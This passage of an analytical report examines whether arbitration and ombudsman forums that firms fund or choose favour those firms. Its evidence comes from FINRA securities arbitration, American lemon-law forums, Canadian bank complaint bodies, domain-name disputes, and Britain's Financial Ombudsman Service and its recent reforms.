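*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025), a study of American securities arbitration, is much closer to consumer redress, and it separates the effect of choosing arbitrators from the effect of paying them. When customers accuse a broker of fraud, unauthorised trades or misleading advice, almost every brokerage contract sends them to arbitration at FINRA, a private regulator that the brokerage firms largely fund. The study covers about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. The median customer asked for $240,000, and arbitrators awarded 53% of the requested sum on average.

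FINRA's computer draws a random list of arbitrators for each case, and outside accountants have checked that the draw is random. For most of the period each list had ten names. Each side strikes some names off the list and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case. Larger cases have three arbitrators, each from a separate list. Until 2007 each side could strike as many names as it liked. Since then the number has been fixed, initially at four per list.

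If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, the customer would strike those who favour brokers, the broker would strike those who favour customers, and someone in the middle would get the case. Favouring either side would not win an arbitrator more work.

Egan and colleagues first measured how much arbitrators differ. They compared awards in similar cases, accounting for the allegation, product, claim size, place, year and adviser's record. These details explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised the figure to 55%. About half of that rise is an artefact of adding thousands of names to a regression, since the figure still reached 37% when the researchers shuffled the arbitrators among cases at random. The rest reflects real differences between arbitrators. After correcting for noise, the researchers estimate that an arbitrator one standard deviation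 friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim.

For 536 cases, the data include both the full list of arbitrators and the one selected. Among arbitrators with at least five awards in the data and a record of chairing panels, those who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average awards. Across everyone on the lists, the effect is less than half as strong and only borderline significant, perhaps because two or three awards are too few to show how an arbitrator usually decides.

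The list comparison looks at arbitrators who were available for the same case, so the strength of the case can't explain who was chosen. The 2007 rule change is also hard to reconcile with the idea that some arbitrators look friendly to the industry only because they get weaker cases. When FINRA limited strikes to four, the firms' advantage shrank by more than half and awards rose by about 5 points.

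The firms' advantage seems to come from knowing more about the arbitrators. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. Customers receive a report on each candidate that lists past case numbers, and they could look up every case, but hardly anyone would do so for a single claim. Customers with lawyers who specialise in this kind of arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators that customers without a lawyer got. Having a non-specialist lawyer made no measurable difference.

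Once the researchers controlled for the type of case, firms with more arbitration experience did not clearly get friendlier arbitrators than less experienced firms. This result fits Galanter's theory less well. Perhaps even a broker who rarely faces a claim can hire lawyers who know the arbitrators.

### Why the whole pool leans

These comparisons measure arbitrators against each other, so they would not detect a bias towards the industry that all arbitrators shared equally. Egan and colleagues built a model to estimate this shared bias.

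Each arbitrator in the model has a belief *b* about the fair award, as a share of the claim, and chooses the award *a* that she will actually give. She earns a fee *F* only if she gets the case. Departing from her belief bothers her, and θ measures how much. Her expected gain is

Γ(a) × (F − θ|a − b|)

where Γ(a) is her chance of getting the case. The firm knows what every arbitrator would award and strikes the *k* most generous names on a list of *n*. The customer knows nothing about them and strikes *k* names at random. Everyone whom the firm spares then has the same chance, 1/(n − k), and everyone whom it strikes has none. A lower award therefore improves an arbitrator's chance of work, and a higher one never does. Her best choice is to go below her belief by

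b − a = F/θ − Γ(a)/|Γ′(a)|

or to stay at her belief if the right-hand side is negative. Γ′(a) is the rate at which her chance changes with her award. F/θ is the largest cut she would accept for the fee. The second term shrinks when a small cut buys a much better chance, so stiffer competition makes her lean further.

Egan and colleagues set the fee F at $1,200 for a typical four-day case and chose θ so that the model reproduced the rise in awards after 2007. On these figures, an arbitrator will cut an award by one percentage point for an extra $100, so F/θ is 12 percentage points. If arbitrators cared only about money, they would all end up giving the lowest award possible, however small the fee.

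In a simple example, a customer claims $100,000 from a broker, and each side can strike one name from a list of three arbitrators. Anna thinks a fair award is 50% of the claim, Boris 60% and Carla 70%. Picking one at random gives an average award of 60%. If both sides know these views, the customer strikes Anna, the broker strikes Carla, and Boris awards 60%.

Now suppose that only the broker knows them. The broker strikes Carla, and the customer strikes a name at random. If the customer strikes Anna, Boris gets the case, and if she strikes Boris, Anna gets it. If both strike Carla, Anna and Boris are equally likely to get it. So each gets the case half the time, and the average award falls to 55%.

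Carla never gets work, so she has a reason to lower her offer. If she offers 59%, the broker will strike Boris instead. Offering 11 points below her belief causes her discomfort equivalent to losing $1,100, but the fee is $1,200. Boris then has to go lower to stay on the list. Carla will follow him down to 58%, where her discomfort equals the fee, so Boris is safe at 57%. If the fee were $2,400, she would go as low as 46%, and both Boris and Anna would have to offer 45% to stay on the list.

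| Arrangement | Anna | Boris | Carla | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Both sides know the arbitrators | 50%, customer strikes | 60% | 70%, broker strikes | 60% |
| Only the broker knows, and arbitrators follow their beliefs | 50% | 60% | 70%, broker strikes | 55% |
| Only the broker knows, and the fee is $1,200 | 50% | 57% | 58%, broker strikes | 53.5% |
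| Only the broker knows, and the fee is $2,400 | 45% | 45% | 46%, broker strikes | 45% |

Real arbitrators don't know who else will be on the list, so in the full model they respond to the competition they expect. Even someone like Anna then has a reason to lean toward brokers, because she might share a list with two people who are friendlier to them than she is.

### What the model implies for reform

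Egan and colleagues estimate that if neither side had any say in choosing arbitrators, the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the claim. That increase is worth roughly $60,000 on the average claim of about $750,000, but about $19,000 on the median claim, because a few very large claims pull up the average. Most of the increase would be in awards that are large relative to the claim. The 90th-percentile award would rise from 73% to 89% of the claim, while the lowest awards would barely change.

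About 60% of the loss comes from firms' skill in striking the right arbitrators, and about 40% from the whole pool's bias toward firms. A customer who hires a specialist lawyer can recover the part due to striking but not the part due to the pool's bias, because arbitrators set their awards with ordinary customers in mind. If most customers were well informed, that bias would fade for everyone, including the uninformed. But each customer pays for her own specialist lawyer and shares this benefit with strangers, so too few will hire one.

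The model also implies that some reforms could backfire. Doubling arbitrators' fees would lower the average award by 6 points, or about $45,000, because each arbitrator would have more to lose when the broker strikes her name. FINRA has considered raising arbitrators' pay, and a common argument for doing so is that it would help them set their biases aside. Raising the number of strikes from four to six would also lower the average award by 6 points, while lengthening the list from ten names to fifteen would raise it by 3.7. In 2017 FINRA made both of these changes to some of its lists, which in the model produces a net loss to customers of 0.7 points. If customers knew the arbitrators as well as brokers do, higher pay and more strikes would both pull awards towards the middle.

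These figures are uncertain because the study has no outside measure of the correct award. Its benchmark is the award the arbitrators themselves would think fair, which the researchers infer from the model. About 40% of the arbitrators have worked in the securities industry, so their sense of fairness may already favour brokers, in which case 61% is too low. But experience can push awards in either direction. Arbitrators who had faced customer complaints gave lower awards, while those whom the industry had fired gave higher ones. Brokers could argue that the benchmark is too generous, and the data can't show whether it is.

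The model also treats every customer as ignorant, so it overstates the bias to the extent that customers hire specialists. However, the study covers only cases that reached an award. A broker who expects a friendly arbitrator has little reason to offer much in a settlement, so customers who settle probably lose something too.

FINRA's rules fix the arbitrators' pay, so a broker can't pay more for a decision it likes, but brokers still do better than they should. A fixed charge such as a compulsory levy therefore protects customers only if the firm also has no say over who decides. In the model, removing the arbitrators' hope of future work but still letting both sides strike candidates would raise awards by only about 1 point, while taking the choice away from both sides would raise them by 8. This is probably because arbitrators who follow their own beliefs differ more from one another,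 which makes it more valuable to know whom to strike.

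## Do forums that firms sponsor or choose reach different results?

In securities arbitration, brokers gain by striking individual arbitrators from a list. In other industries, firms choose the whole forum, or set one up and pay for it. To find out whether such forums reach different results, researchers need to compare them with another forum that hears the same kind of complaint under similar law. American laws on defective new cars come close to allowing this comparison.

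### Defective cars in California and Vermont

Every American state has a "lemon law", which entitles the buyer of a new car to a refund or a replacement if the maker can't fix a serious defect after a reasonable number of attempts. The law presumes the maker has had enough chances once repairs have kept the car off the road for 30 days in its first 18 months, or once the maker has tried to repair it three times (in Vermont) or four times (in California). A Californian who wins in court can also collect legal fees and a penalty of up to twice her losses.

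Carmakers responded by creating their own forums for buyers' complaints. *The Privatization of Public Legal Rights* (Talesh, 2009) traces the results through about 4,000 pages of California's legislative records. The makers lobbied legislators to recognise the forums, presenting them as an efficient and informal way to keep customers satisfied. Legislators and courts agreed without formally evaluating how well the forums worked. A Californian who skips the maker's forum and sues now loses the presumption that the maker had enough chances to repair the car, and must prove it herself. According to *The devil is in the details* (Talesh and Alter, 2020), all fifty states now make buyers go through arbitration before they can rely on the presumption in court.

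In California, carmakers hire outside organisations to run their forums, and a single arbitrator hears each case. Vermont buyers can choose between a carmaker-funded forum and a state board. The governor appoints the board's five members: three ordinary citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert.

Talesh's *How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters* (2012) compared outcomes in Vermont and California from 1996 to 2007. Buyers won a refund or replacement about twice as often from Vermont's board as from California's private forums. About half of the Californians who won got something else, such as another repair attempt or repayment of an expense.

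These rough proportions imply that buyers won some remedy about as often in California as in Vermont. The two forums would therefore look equally generous if judged by uphold rates, although many of the winning buyers in California were awarded only another repair attempt by the maker. Buyers, makers and state regulators all said in interviews or surveys that they did not count another repair as a win for the buyer.

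One of the Californian trainers defended these awards, arguing that another repair can be fairer when the maker has a real fix. That is a reasonable view of fairness, but the law gives a buyer who meets the presumption the choice of a refund or a replacement. The comparison is still a little unfair to California, because Vermont's board can order only a refund or a replacement and so can't compromise on a doubtful case. Some Californians who got a repair would probably have got nothing in Vermont.

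### What the arbitrators learned

Two of the three organisations that ran the Californian forums let Talesh sit in on their two- or three-day arbitrator training. One recruited only lawyers as arbitrators, but the trainers at both were not lawyers. The trainers told arbitrators to set aside what they knew about legal procedure and rely on a manual, which included some statutes and cases and left out others. They also forbade further legal research.

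Trainers taught arbitrators to rely on whatever the parties brought to the hearing. One said arbitrators should not ask a buyer how a defect affected her use of the car, because the question would help her prove her case. But a buyer's case depends on whether the defect substantially impairs the car's use, value or safety, and a buyer who doesn't know that may never mention those effects. Trainers also discouraged arbitrators from appointing an independent technical expert, because it took time. Carmakers often brought their own experts, and buyers rarely did.

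After a few manufacturers complained that some buyers took too long, one organisation advised arbitrators to give the parties 20 minutes to present their case and five minutes to close. A trainer at the other organisation admitted that manufacturers were "too involved in the process" and that their preferences usually prevailed.

None of these rules concerns who should win, and most are easy to defend. American judges also leave it to the parties to prove their cases. But the rules help makers because they arrive with the repair records, a mechanic and experience of earlier hearings. In Vermont, board members questioned both sides, and the technical expert could contradict the maker's account of the defect. Vermont was stricter in banning hearsay and late documents, which could hurt an unprepared buyer, but it set no time limit.

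Talesh's evidence on Vermont is weaker than his evidence on California. Vermont had no formal training for him to observe, so he relied mostly on what the board's members and staff told him, and they viewed the board favorably.

Talesh and Alter then attended 16 hearings in California and 10 in Vermont, and used recordings of another 31 in Vermont. They concluded that the private forums' training brought business values such as efficiency and managerial discretion into the hearings, where those values gave makers subtle advantages. They called these values a "hidden curriculum", a term from research on schools for values that a course passes on while appearing neutral. However, they went in looking for the differences that Talesh had described in 2012. Observers who didn't know about the earlier study would have provided a better test.

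Talesh warns that his data do not show that the design of the forums caused the gap in outcomes. He compared only two states, and both refused to give him the written complaints he needed to check whether the cases were alike. Settlement rates can't explain much of the gap, because manufacturers settled 28% of cases before the hearing in Vermont and 30% in California.

The difference in results could have other causes. Vermont's legal presumption in the buyer's favor requires one fewer repair attempt than California's. Californians with strong cases also have a reason to skip arbitration and sue, because a court can add a penalty and legal fees. If they do, the arbitrators are left with weaker cases. A Vermont buyer who goes to the state board gives up the right to sue, apart from a narrow appeal. Even if the choice of forum were shown to affect results, we could not attribute the effect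 to the makers' money, because the forums also differ in training, panel size and available remedies.

### Canadian banks that chose their own judge

In Canada, it is possible to compare two complaint bodies that banks funded. The first, a banking ombudsman created in 1996, later took on investment complaints and became the non-profit Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI). In 2008 the Royal Bank of Canada moved its customers' complaints to a new competitor, the ADR Chambers Banking Ombuds Office (ADRBO), a branch of a for-profit dispute-resolution company. By 2020 four of the six biggest banks were using ADRBO. Customers had to use the body their bank had chosen.

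OBSI based each bank's fee on its size and the number and complexity of its cases. ADRBO charged banks an annual amount that depended on the number of files, plus an hourly rate for investigations. Consumer groups argued that the hourly rate compromised ADRBO's independence.

The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC), the national regulator, reviewed both bodies and published its findings in 2020. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Strengthening Canada's External Complaint Handling System* (2021), the review found that the two bodies sided with the banks about equally often, and found no evidence that the for-profit body treated banks more favourably.

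Global News' *Have a complaint against your bank?* reports that ADRBO completed 94 investigations in 2018, of which 74% favoured the bank, 12% favoured the customer and the rest had split results. OBSI completed 417, of which almost 30% favoured the customer. If split results count as wins, ADRBO's customers won at least partly in 26% of cases, close to OBSI's figure.

These figures are evidence against gross bias at ADRBO, but they can't rule out a smaller bias. With only 94 files, chance could move ADRBO's rate by about nine percentage points in either direction. The two bodies also handled complaints about different banks, and complaints against one bank can be much stronger than those against another. OBSI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists results by bank for the first full year in which OBSI handled all of them. Customers of TD, which had used ADRBO, got a satisfactory resolution in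 19% of closed cases, compared with 39% for Capital One's customers, even though OBSI decided both sets of cases.

The 2025 figures are slight evidence that ADRBO was impartial. Royal Bank and TD customers together got a satisfactory resolution in 24% of cases, against 31% for customers of CIBC and Bank of Montreal, the two big banks that had stayed with OBSI. If the banks differed in the same way in 2018, an impartial ADRBO would have upheld somewhat fewer complaints than OBSI, as it did. However, OBSI includes goodwill payments and early settlements in these percentages, and the difference between the banks may have changed in the seven years since 2018.

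The number of complaints raises a more serious doubt. In 2018 ADRBO handled 18% of the investigations the two bodies completed, although it served Royal Bank and TD, the country's two largest banks. In 2025 those two banks accounted for 35% of the banking cases OBSI closed. A wave of fraud complaints and new rules for banks may explain some of the change. But many customers with complaints may also never have reached ADRBO, or may have given up on the way, and uphold rates don't include them.

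The regulator saw differences in how the bodies handled the complaints they received. It said ADRBO was not meeting expectations for effectiveness and that the quality of its files was inconsistent. Consumers Council of Canada quotes the regulator's finding that ADRBO did not give investigators detailed instructions, while OBSI had well-developed protocols. Two bodies can uphold the same share of complaints even if one investigates less thoroughly, especially if customers with the hardest cases to prove drop out.

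Each body could also lose banks to the other. If that made both a little more cautious about ruling against banks, their rates would still match. As with FINRA's arbitrators, comparing them would not reveal a shared lean toward banks.

Despite the similar rates, the Department of Finance's paper records the regulator's concern that letting banks choose the body makes it seem less fair to customers, and the World Bank's warning that such a choice poses severe risks to impartiality. The regulator also complained that competition between the bodies made the system more complex and harder to supervise, and noted that only two of the six biggest banks had chosen the body that came closer to international best practice.

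The regulator stopped short of recommending a single body in 2020, but the government announced one in its 2022 budget, and FCAC (2022) supported the change. OBSI became the only body for federally regulated banks on 1 November 2024 (Schofield, 2024). Canada thus ended the banks' choice of body without proof that this choice had ever changed a decision. That was defensible, because customers who distrust a body may not use it, and a single system is simpler. The change also added to OBSI's workload. It opened 113% more banking cases in 2025 than in 2024, and by the end of 2025 some customers were waiting up to eight weeks for an investigator.

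### Trademark owners who pick the provider

In disputes over internet domain names, the complainant, usually a company, chooses the forum. Since 1999, a policy of ICANN, the organisation that oversees domain names, has let trademark owners bring a case to any approved dispute-resolution provider if they think someone has registered their name in bad faith. The provider appoints one panellist to decide the case, unless either party asks for three.

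Four providers were competing to decide domain name disputes when Geist (2001), in *Fair.com?*, reviewed all 3,094 decisions up to July 2001. Trademark owners won 81% of them. Pinsent Masons' *Study says domain name disputes are unfair* reports that 90% of complainants went to the two providers that most often ruled for complainants. These were the arbitration centre of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where complainants won 82.2% of cases, and the National Arbitration Forum, an American company, where they won 82.9%.

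Trademark owners who bring domain-name complaints choose the provider that hears them. Geist argued in an interview with IT World Canada that this gave providers a financial reason to favour trademark owners, since past results were public and a high win rate attracted more cases. The provider eResolution, which had ruled for complainants less often than the two leading providers, closed in December 2001. Geist (2002), in *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse*, called it the first victim of this "forum shopping". Other factors may have contributed to the closure, but being less popular with complainants would have made it harder for eResolution to attract cases.

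The choice of panellist also seemed to matter. Complainants won just over 83% of cases when the provider appointed a single panellist, but only 60% before panels of three, where the provider had less control over who sat. Geist concluded that providers steered most single-panellist cases towards people who tended to favour complainants.

The gap of 23 points overstates the effect. About a third of registrants in the early cases never responded, and complainants won 98% of those cases. A registrant who asks for three panellists has to share the extra cost, and so almost certainly intends to defend the case. If a third of the single-panellist cases went undefended, complainants won about 75% of the others, and the gap among defended cases is 15 points. Some of the remaining gap may reflect stronger defences, since a registrant with a weak case is unlikely to pay for a bigger panel.

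The evidence on how cases were assigned to panellists is harder to dismiss. *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* (Geist, 2010) describes an update by the lawyer Zak Muscovitch, who found that one panellist had handled nearly 10% of the almost 10,000 cases at the National Arbitration Forum. The Forum's busiest panellists also ruled for complainants much more often than its typical panellist did. *WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum. Why?* (Domain Name Wire, 2010) reports a similar analysis of WIPO's cases that found the opposite pattern. Both providers depended on complainants for business, so that dependence does not necessarily lead a provider to assign cases this way.

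### The National Arbitration Forum and credit card debt

The National Arbitration Forum had a much bigger business arbitrating unpaid credit card debts. The lender chose the forum by naming it in the small print of the card agreement, and the lender or a debt collector normally brought the claim. By 2009 the forum was the largest arbitrator of these disputes in the United States.

On 14 July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the National Arbitration Forum, alleging that it presented itself as neutral while having extensive ties to the debt-collection industry. According to ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties*, the state alleged that the Forum had encouraged card issuers to write it into their contracts. It also alleged that hedge funds with ties to a large debt-collection agency owned a stake in the Forum through an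 entity set up to hide the connection.

The Forum denied the allegations but settled within a week, agreeing to stop administering consumer arbitrations from 24 July. Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) notes that the Forum could continue handling domain-name disputes, where trademark owners could still choose it.

The case settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and nobody established that the Forum's arbitrators had decided particular cases wrongly. Win rates could not have shown this, because most people whom a lender pursues for a card debt probably do owe the money, and many never respond, so a fair arbitrator would rule for lenders most of the time. The quick settlement is also weak evidence of guilt, since a company facing a state lawsuit and a congressional hearing in the same month may settle even if it has a defence.

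But if the ownership claims are true, the win rate hardly matters, because an investor who profits from collecting a debt should not own part of the company that decides whether the borrower owes it. Borrowers also could not have objected to a connection they did not know about.

### What the four cases show together

In none of these cases has who pays for a forum, or who chooses it, been shown to affect its decisions. There is much better evidence on how a forum can favour firms even when none of its arbitrators does. A Californian arbitrator could follow the manual conscientiously, hear 20 minutes of evidence from a buyer who didn't know what to prove, and reach the decision that the evidence supported. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the file. To detect the problem, they would have to look at the training, the hearing rules, the available remedies and the complaints that were never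 made.

The cases also suggest that whether a body can lose business matters more than whether an industry funds it. In domain-name disputes, Canadian banking and card-debt arbitration, the party that chose the forum was usually the one that used it repeatedly. Competition for business therefore gave forums an incentive to favor that party. In Canada and in American consumer arbitration, that incentive was removed only when a public authority intervened.

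A forum can include industry members without being under a firm's control. Vermont's board always included a car dealer, who had one of its five votes and no say over who else sat on it. The board still ordered refunds and replacements about twice as often as the Californian forums.

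## How impartial are ombudsmen that every firm in a sector must fund?

Every firm that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service covers must help to pay for it, and no firm can choose or reject the person who decides its case. Banks also cannot move their customers' complaints to another body, as some of Canada's biggest banks did. If forums favour firms mainly because firms can take their business elsewhere, this one should be fairer. The evidence points that way, but it is not strong. *Report of the Independent Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (Lloyd, 2018) found no consistent bias towards the banks, but its checks could have missed a small one. Many firms believe that the service favours their customers, and the government has recently acted on part of their complaint.

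### Who controls the money, the board and the test

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, approves the Financial Ombudsman Service's budget and sets the levy. The service sets its own case fees with the FCA's consent. The FCA also appoints the service's board, and in October 2026 it chose a new chair, Liam Coleman, with the Treasury's approval (FCA, *Liam Coleman appointed as chair of the Financial Ombudsman Service*, 2026). The service appoints the ombudsmen, most of whom earn a salary. In 2018 it also paid some outside ombudsmen by the case, but it assigned the cases itself, so a firm could not reward them with more work.

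The service earns the same fee whoever wins a case, but case fees give it a reason to want more complaints, and people will bring more complaints to a body that often upholds them. In theory, then, any bias from case fees should favour complainants.

Lloyd advised the service and the FCA to consider a levy based on the complaints each firm had failed to resolve itself. He thought this would push firms to behave better and would remove any perception that case fees influenced decisions. The funding has shifted only a little since then, and most of it still comes from case fees. Kenning (2026) reported in *FOS trims forecast for insurance cases* that the levy rose from £70 million to £86 million for 2026/27. Since April 2025, firms have paid no fee on their first three complaints each year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*.

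An ombudsman must decide by what is, in her opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". She must consider the law, the regulator's rules, industry codes and good industry practice, but she can depart from the law if she explains why. This makes the service more flexible than a court but harder to predict.

A customer can reject an ombudsman's decision, but a firm can only ask for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

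Judicial review is expensive, which gives large firms some leverage. Lloyd found that some financial firms, and some of the claims companies that bring complaints for a share of the payout, routinely threatened legal action at every stage. *FOS on the hook for millions in legal fees to Barclays and Natwest* (Norman, 2026) reports that the service expects to pay large banks well over £1 million in legal fees after a High Court ruling in 2026. Bills like that may make an ombudsman more careful about ruling against firms that can afford to sue, although nobody has shown that this has happened at the service.

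### How often complainants win

The service upheld 26% of complaints between April and June 2026, or 30% excluding those about motor finance commission, which lenders paid to car dealers for arranging loans (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). Legal challenges held up most of the commission complaints, but the service was closing those that had no good claim and upheld none of them. Judging by the two percentages, these made up about one in eight of the cases it closed, and they lowered the overall rate without any ombudsman becoming stricter.

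The rate was 33% for July to September 2025, according to RPC's *FOS Complaints Newsletter* (2026), and 27% for October to December (31% excluding motor finance).

The differences between products are much larger. Rates for April to June 2026 ranged from 7% for critical illness cover to 33% for one type of life insurance, according to Health & Protection's *Protection and health insurance complaints continue rising*. The consumer group Which? found that the service had sided with customers in more than half of home insurance cases (Visavadia, 2026, *Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims*).

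Rates also vary between firms. The service publishes results for every firm about which it received and resolved at least 45 complaints, most recently for the nine months to March 2026. These results may help test for favouritism, because a few firms pay a large share of the fees. In 2018, eight firms accounted for about two-thirds of all cases. If the service favoured its biggest payers, they would win more often than smaller firms selling the same products.

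Firms would also win more often if they had better complaints departments. In the 2010s the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service decided more than a million complaints about payment protection insurance (PPI), which banks had sold to millions of borrowers who didn't need it or couldn't claim on it. The share of complaints it upheld fell for several years, to 36% in 2017/18. The service said banks had learned from its earlier decisions and were settling the clear cases themselves. That is plausible, but the figures alone cannot confirm it.

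### The 2018 broadcast and the Lloyd review

In March 2018 the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* showed secretly filmed footage of the service's staff. The programme alleged that some could not handle complex complaints, that some were biased against victims of card fraud and people with payday loans, and that pressure to close cases quickly made staff more likely to decide in favour of the banks. The service's board asked Richard Lloyd, a former head of Which?, to investigate. He had about two months and interviewed more than 70 staff.

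Lloyd tested the allegation about pressure. In August 2017, managers had cut the target for investigators from five cases a week to 3.5. If the higher target had pushed staff into rejecting good complaints, the uphold rate should have risen after the cut, but it fell slightly. This is decent evidence against one cause of bias, although the service was reorganising at the time. Any bias unrelated to speed would have been present both before and after the change, so this comparison would not reveal it.

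Lloyd also examined staff incentives. A case counted towards an investigator's target only once it was finished, and customers were on average twice as likely as firms to ask for an ombudsman's decision. Rejecting a complaint therefore put the target at greater risk than upholding it. This incentive protects only customers who know they can ask for an ombudsman's decision. Lloyd worried that a poorly trained investigator might reject a claim to avoid a technical argument with the firm, expecting the customer to give up.

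The evidence on the two groups named in the broadcast was mixed. The service upheld about 60% of payday loan complaints in 2017, and it assessed the lender's checks rather than how the borrower spent the money. On fraud, it was still reconsidering when a customer who had lost money should count as grossly negligent, and meanwhile about 4,000 cases were under special management. In one fraud case from the broadcast, the investigator sided with the bank, but the bank refunded most of the loss after the customer's representative objected. A customer without a persistent representative might have received nothing.

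Lloyd gave most weight to the service's values when he concluded that it was "not institutionally biased". Staff had reacted to the allegation with horror. It is hard to know how much weight to give their reaction, because people who lean towards firms without realising it would be just as horrified.

MPs on Parliament's Treasury Committee questioned Lloyd about his methods that July. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) records that he had read three individual cases in detail. Charlie Elphicke, one of the MPs, suggested that Lloyd had audited the systems without looking at what was going on underneath, and that some people might call the result a whitewash. Lloyd answered that he had examined data on the whole caseload, and that nobody could personally review 400,000 cases in two months.

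He was right about the 400,000, but a sample would have been enough. A file review of 400 randomly chosen closed cases, like Studdert and Mello's, could have estimated the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points.

The service's own checks could not fill the gap. Lloyd found that most of them measured things like speed, and few tested whether the outcome was right. Nobody was checking whether phone staff turned away valid complaints. This is a serious omission for a body that takes hundreds of thousands of calls a year, because a person turned away on the phone never appears in the uphold rate.

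### The charge that the service favours customers

The uphold rates cannot prove bias in either direction, although some firms and trade bodies told Lloyd that they proved bias against firms. Firms argue more convincingly that the service has acted as a second regulator.

An ombudsman's decision sets no formal precedent, but the FCA's rules require firms to take the service's earlier decisions into account when they handle complaints, and to put recurring problems right for other customers. An ombudsman might decide, for example, that a bank's overdraft letter was unfair to one customer even though it broke no FCA rule. If the bank sent the same letter to 200,000 people and owes each of them £50, that decision could cost it £10 million. No regulator would have consulted on the new standard, and the bank could not have known about it when it sent the letter.

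In its March 2026 announcement *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution*, the government accepted that this had happened in "a small but significant minority of cases", but gave no figure. It said the uncertainty was holding back investment.

The argument is about who should set standards, and it doesn't show that ombudsmen favour customers. An ombudsman who applies a demanding standard to every firm is still impartial, and Parliament told the service to judge fairness as well as compliance. Firms have a stronger complaint about predictability, because a bank can't follow a standard that an ombudsman will work out ten years later.

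Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the service is impartial, because both sets of critics could be right. The firms object mainly to the standards that the service applies to whole classes of complaint, while *Dispatches* was mostly about how individual investigators handled difficult cases. A service could set strict standards for banks and still let an inexperienced investigator reject a fraud victim's complaint without looking at it properly.

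### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Ministers, the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service have responded with several changes. The service confirmed some of them in August 2026, in *Modernising the Redress System*, after a consultation that drew 92 responses. The biggest changes need an Act of Parliament, and a bill reached the House of Lords in May.

| Change | Timing | What it means for a complaint |
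|---|---|---|
| Fees for professional representatives after their first ten cases a year | From April 2025 | Claims companies have a reason to bring only stronger cases |
| Registration stage | Pilot on fraud complaints from October 2026, with rules to follow | The customer must supply the main information before an investigation starts |
| Wider grounds for dismissal | From 1 October 2026 | The service can close a complaint undecided, for example if the firm has already reviewed it under a regulator's requirements |
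| Standards of the time | From 1 October 2026 | The ombudsman judges a firm by the standards that applied when it acted |
| Compliance counts as fairness | In the bill | A firm that met the relevant FCA rules wins |
| Referral to the FCA | In the bill | The service must ask the FCA what an unclear rule means |
| Ten-year limit | In the bill | Older complaints fail unless the FCA makes an exception |

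Most of these changes help firms. Industry respondents to the consultation generally welcomed the new wording of the test, while consumer groups opposed a proposal to remove good industry practice from it. The service kept good practice in the test while Parliament considers the bill. It also refused some firms' requests to make certain dismissals compulsory, so it does not simply do what its funders ask.

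The bill could nonetheless give firms much of what they want. Banks cannot pressure the ombudsman who decides their case, but they can lobby over the rule she has to apply, an advantage Galanter lists for repeat players. The bill's compliance clause would change the result wherever a firm followed the rules and still treated someone badly. How often that happens depends on how broad the rules are. Since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers, and an ombudsman could still find that a bank had broken it by treating a customer callously, even if the bank had followed every other rule. The duty would not protect customers complaining about earlier events.

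The other changes affect who gets a decision. Representatives of all kinds brought 45% of complaints in April to June 2025 and 10% a year later. The charges probably explain part of the fall. An FCA pause on motor finance complaints, many of which had come through claims companies, explains some of it too. Customers who complain for themselves keep the whole payout, but those who would only have complained with help may get nothing.

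Registration could have a similar effect. The service wants it because complaints that arrive without the necessary information take over three weeks longer to reach a first assessment. But in a YouGov survey, about a quarter of respondents said that being asked for information earlier could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. If the people who drop out have weaker evidence, the uphold rate will rise while fewer people receive a remedy. Some firms want more filtering. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026), who heads an advice group, welcomed the reforms partly because AI tools now produce long complaints with little substance.

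The dismissal powers are easier to monitor. In 2024/25 the service dismissed just over 1,000 of more than 225,000 complaints, or less than 0.5%. It has promised to report on the new powers after their first year, and a large rise in dismissals would show that it was using them to turn people away.

### Why people accept a decision

A decision becomes binding when the customer accepts it, so it matters why people accept. Creutzfeldt and Bradford (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, analysed survey answers from 1,306 people who had recently used one of five British ombudsmen. Three of the ombudsmen covered private firms, including the Financial Ombudsman Service, and two covered public bodies. Of the users, 51% were willing to accept the outcome and 39% were not.

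People who felt fairly treated were much more willing to accept the outcome, holding constant other factors, including whether they had won. The researchers measured perceived fairness by asking whether the ombudsman had listened, stayed neutral and shown respect. Someone with an average opinion of the ombudsman's fairness had a 58% chance of being willing to accept the outcome, compared with 17% for someone whose opinion was one standard deviation lower and 91% for someone one standard deviation higher. The chance was 85% for people who got a favourable outcome and 28% for those who did not. People were less willing to accept an outcome they had not expected.

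It made no clear difference whether the ombudsman dealt with companies or public bodies. Fair treatment also mattered as much to people who mainly wanted money as to everyone else, which is surprising because they might be expected to care less about how they were treated.

None of this shows that the decisions were fair. Whether people had won explained, on its own, 45% of the variation in how fair they thought the ombudsman was. Lloyd reports a similar pattern in the Financial Ombudsman Service's own surveys for 2017/18, where satisfaction ranged from about 40% to 90% across groups of users, depending largely on whether they had won. Although users can judge whether someone listened to them, they can't easily tell whether the bank's file supported its story or what another customer with the same complaint received.

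Courtesy could even hide bias. Suppose a bank owes a customer £1,000 and a kind, patient investigator recommends £300. The customer may well accept, and if she accepts an ombudsman's final decision for that amount, she gives up her right to sue for the rest. She would still count as satisfied in a survey, where a curt investigator who recommended the full £1,000 might score worse.

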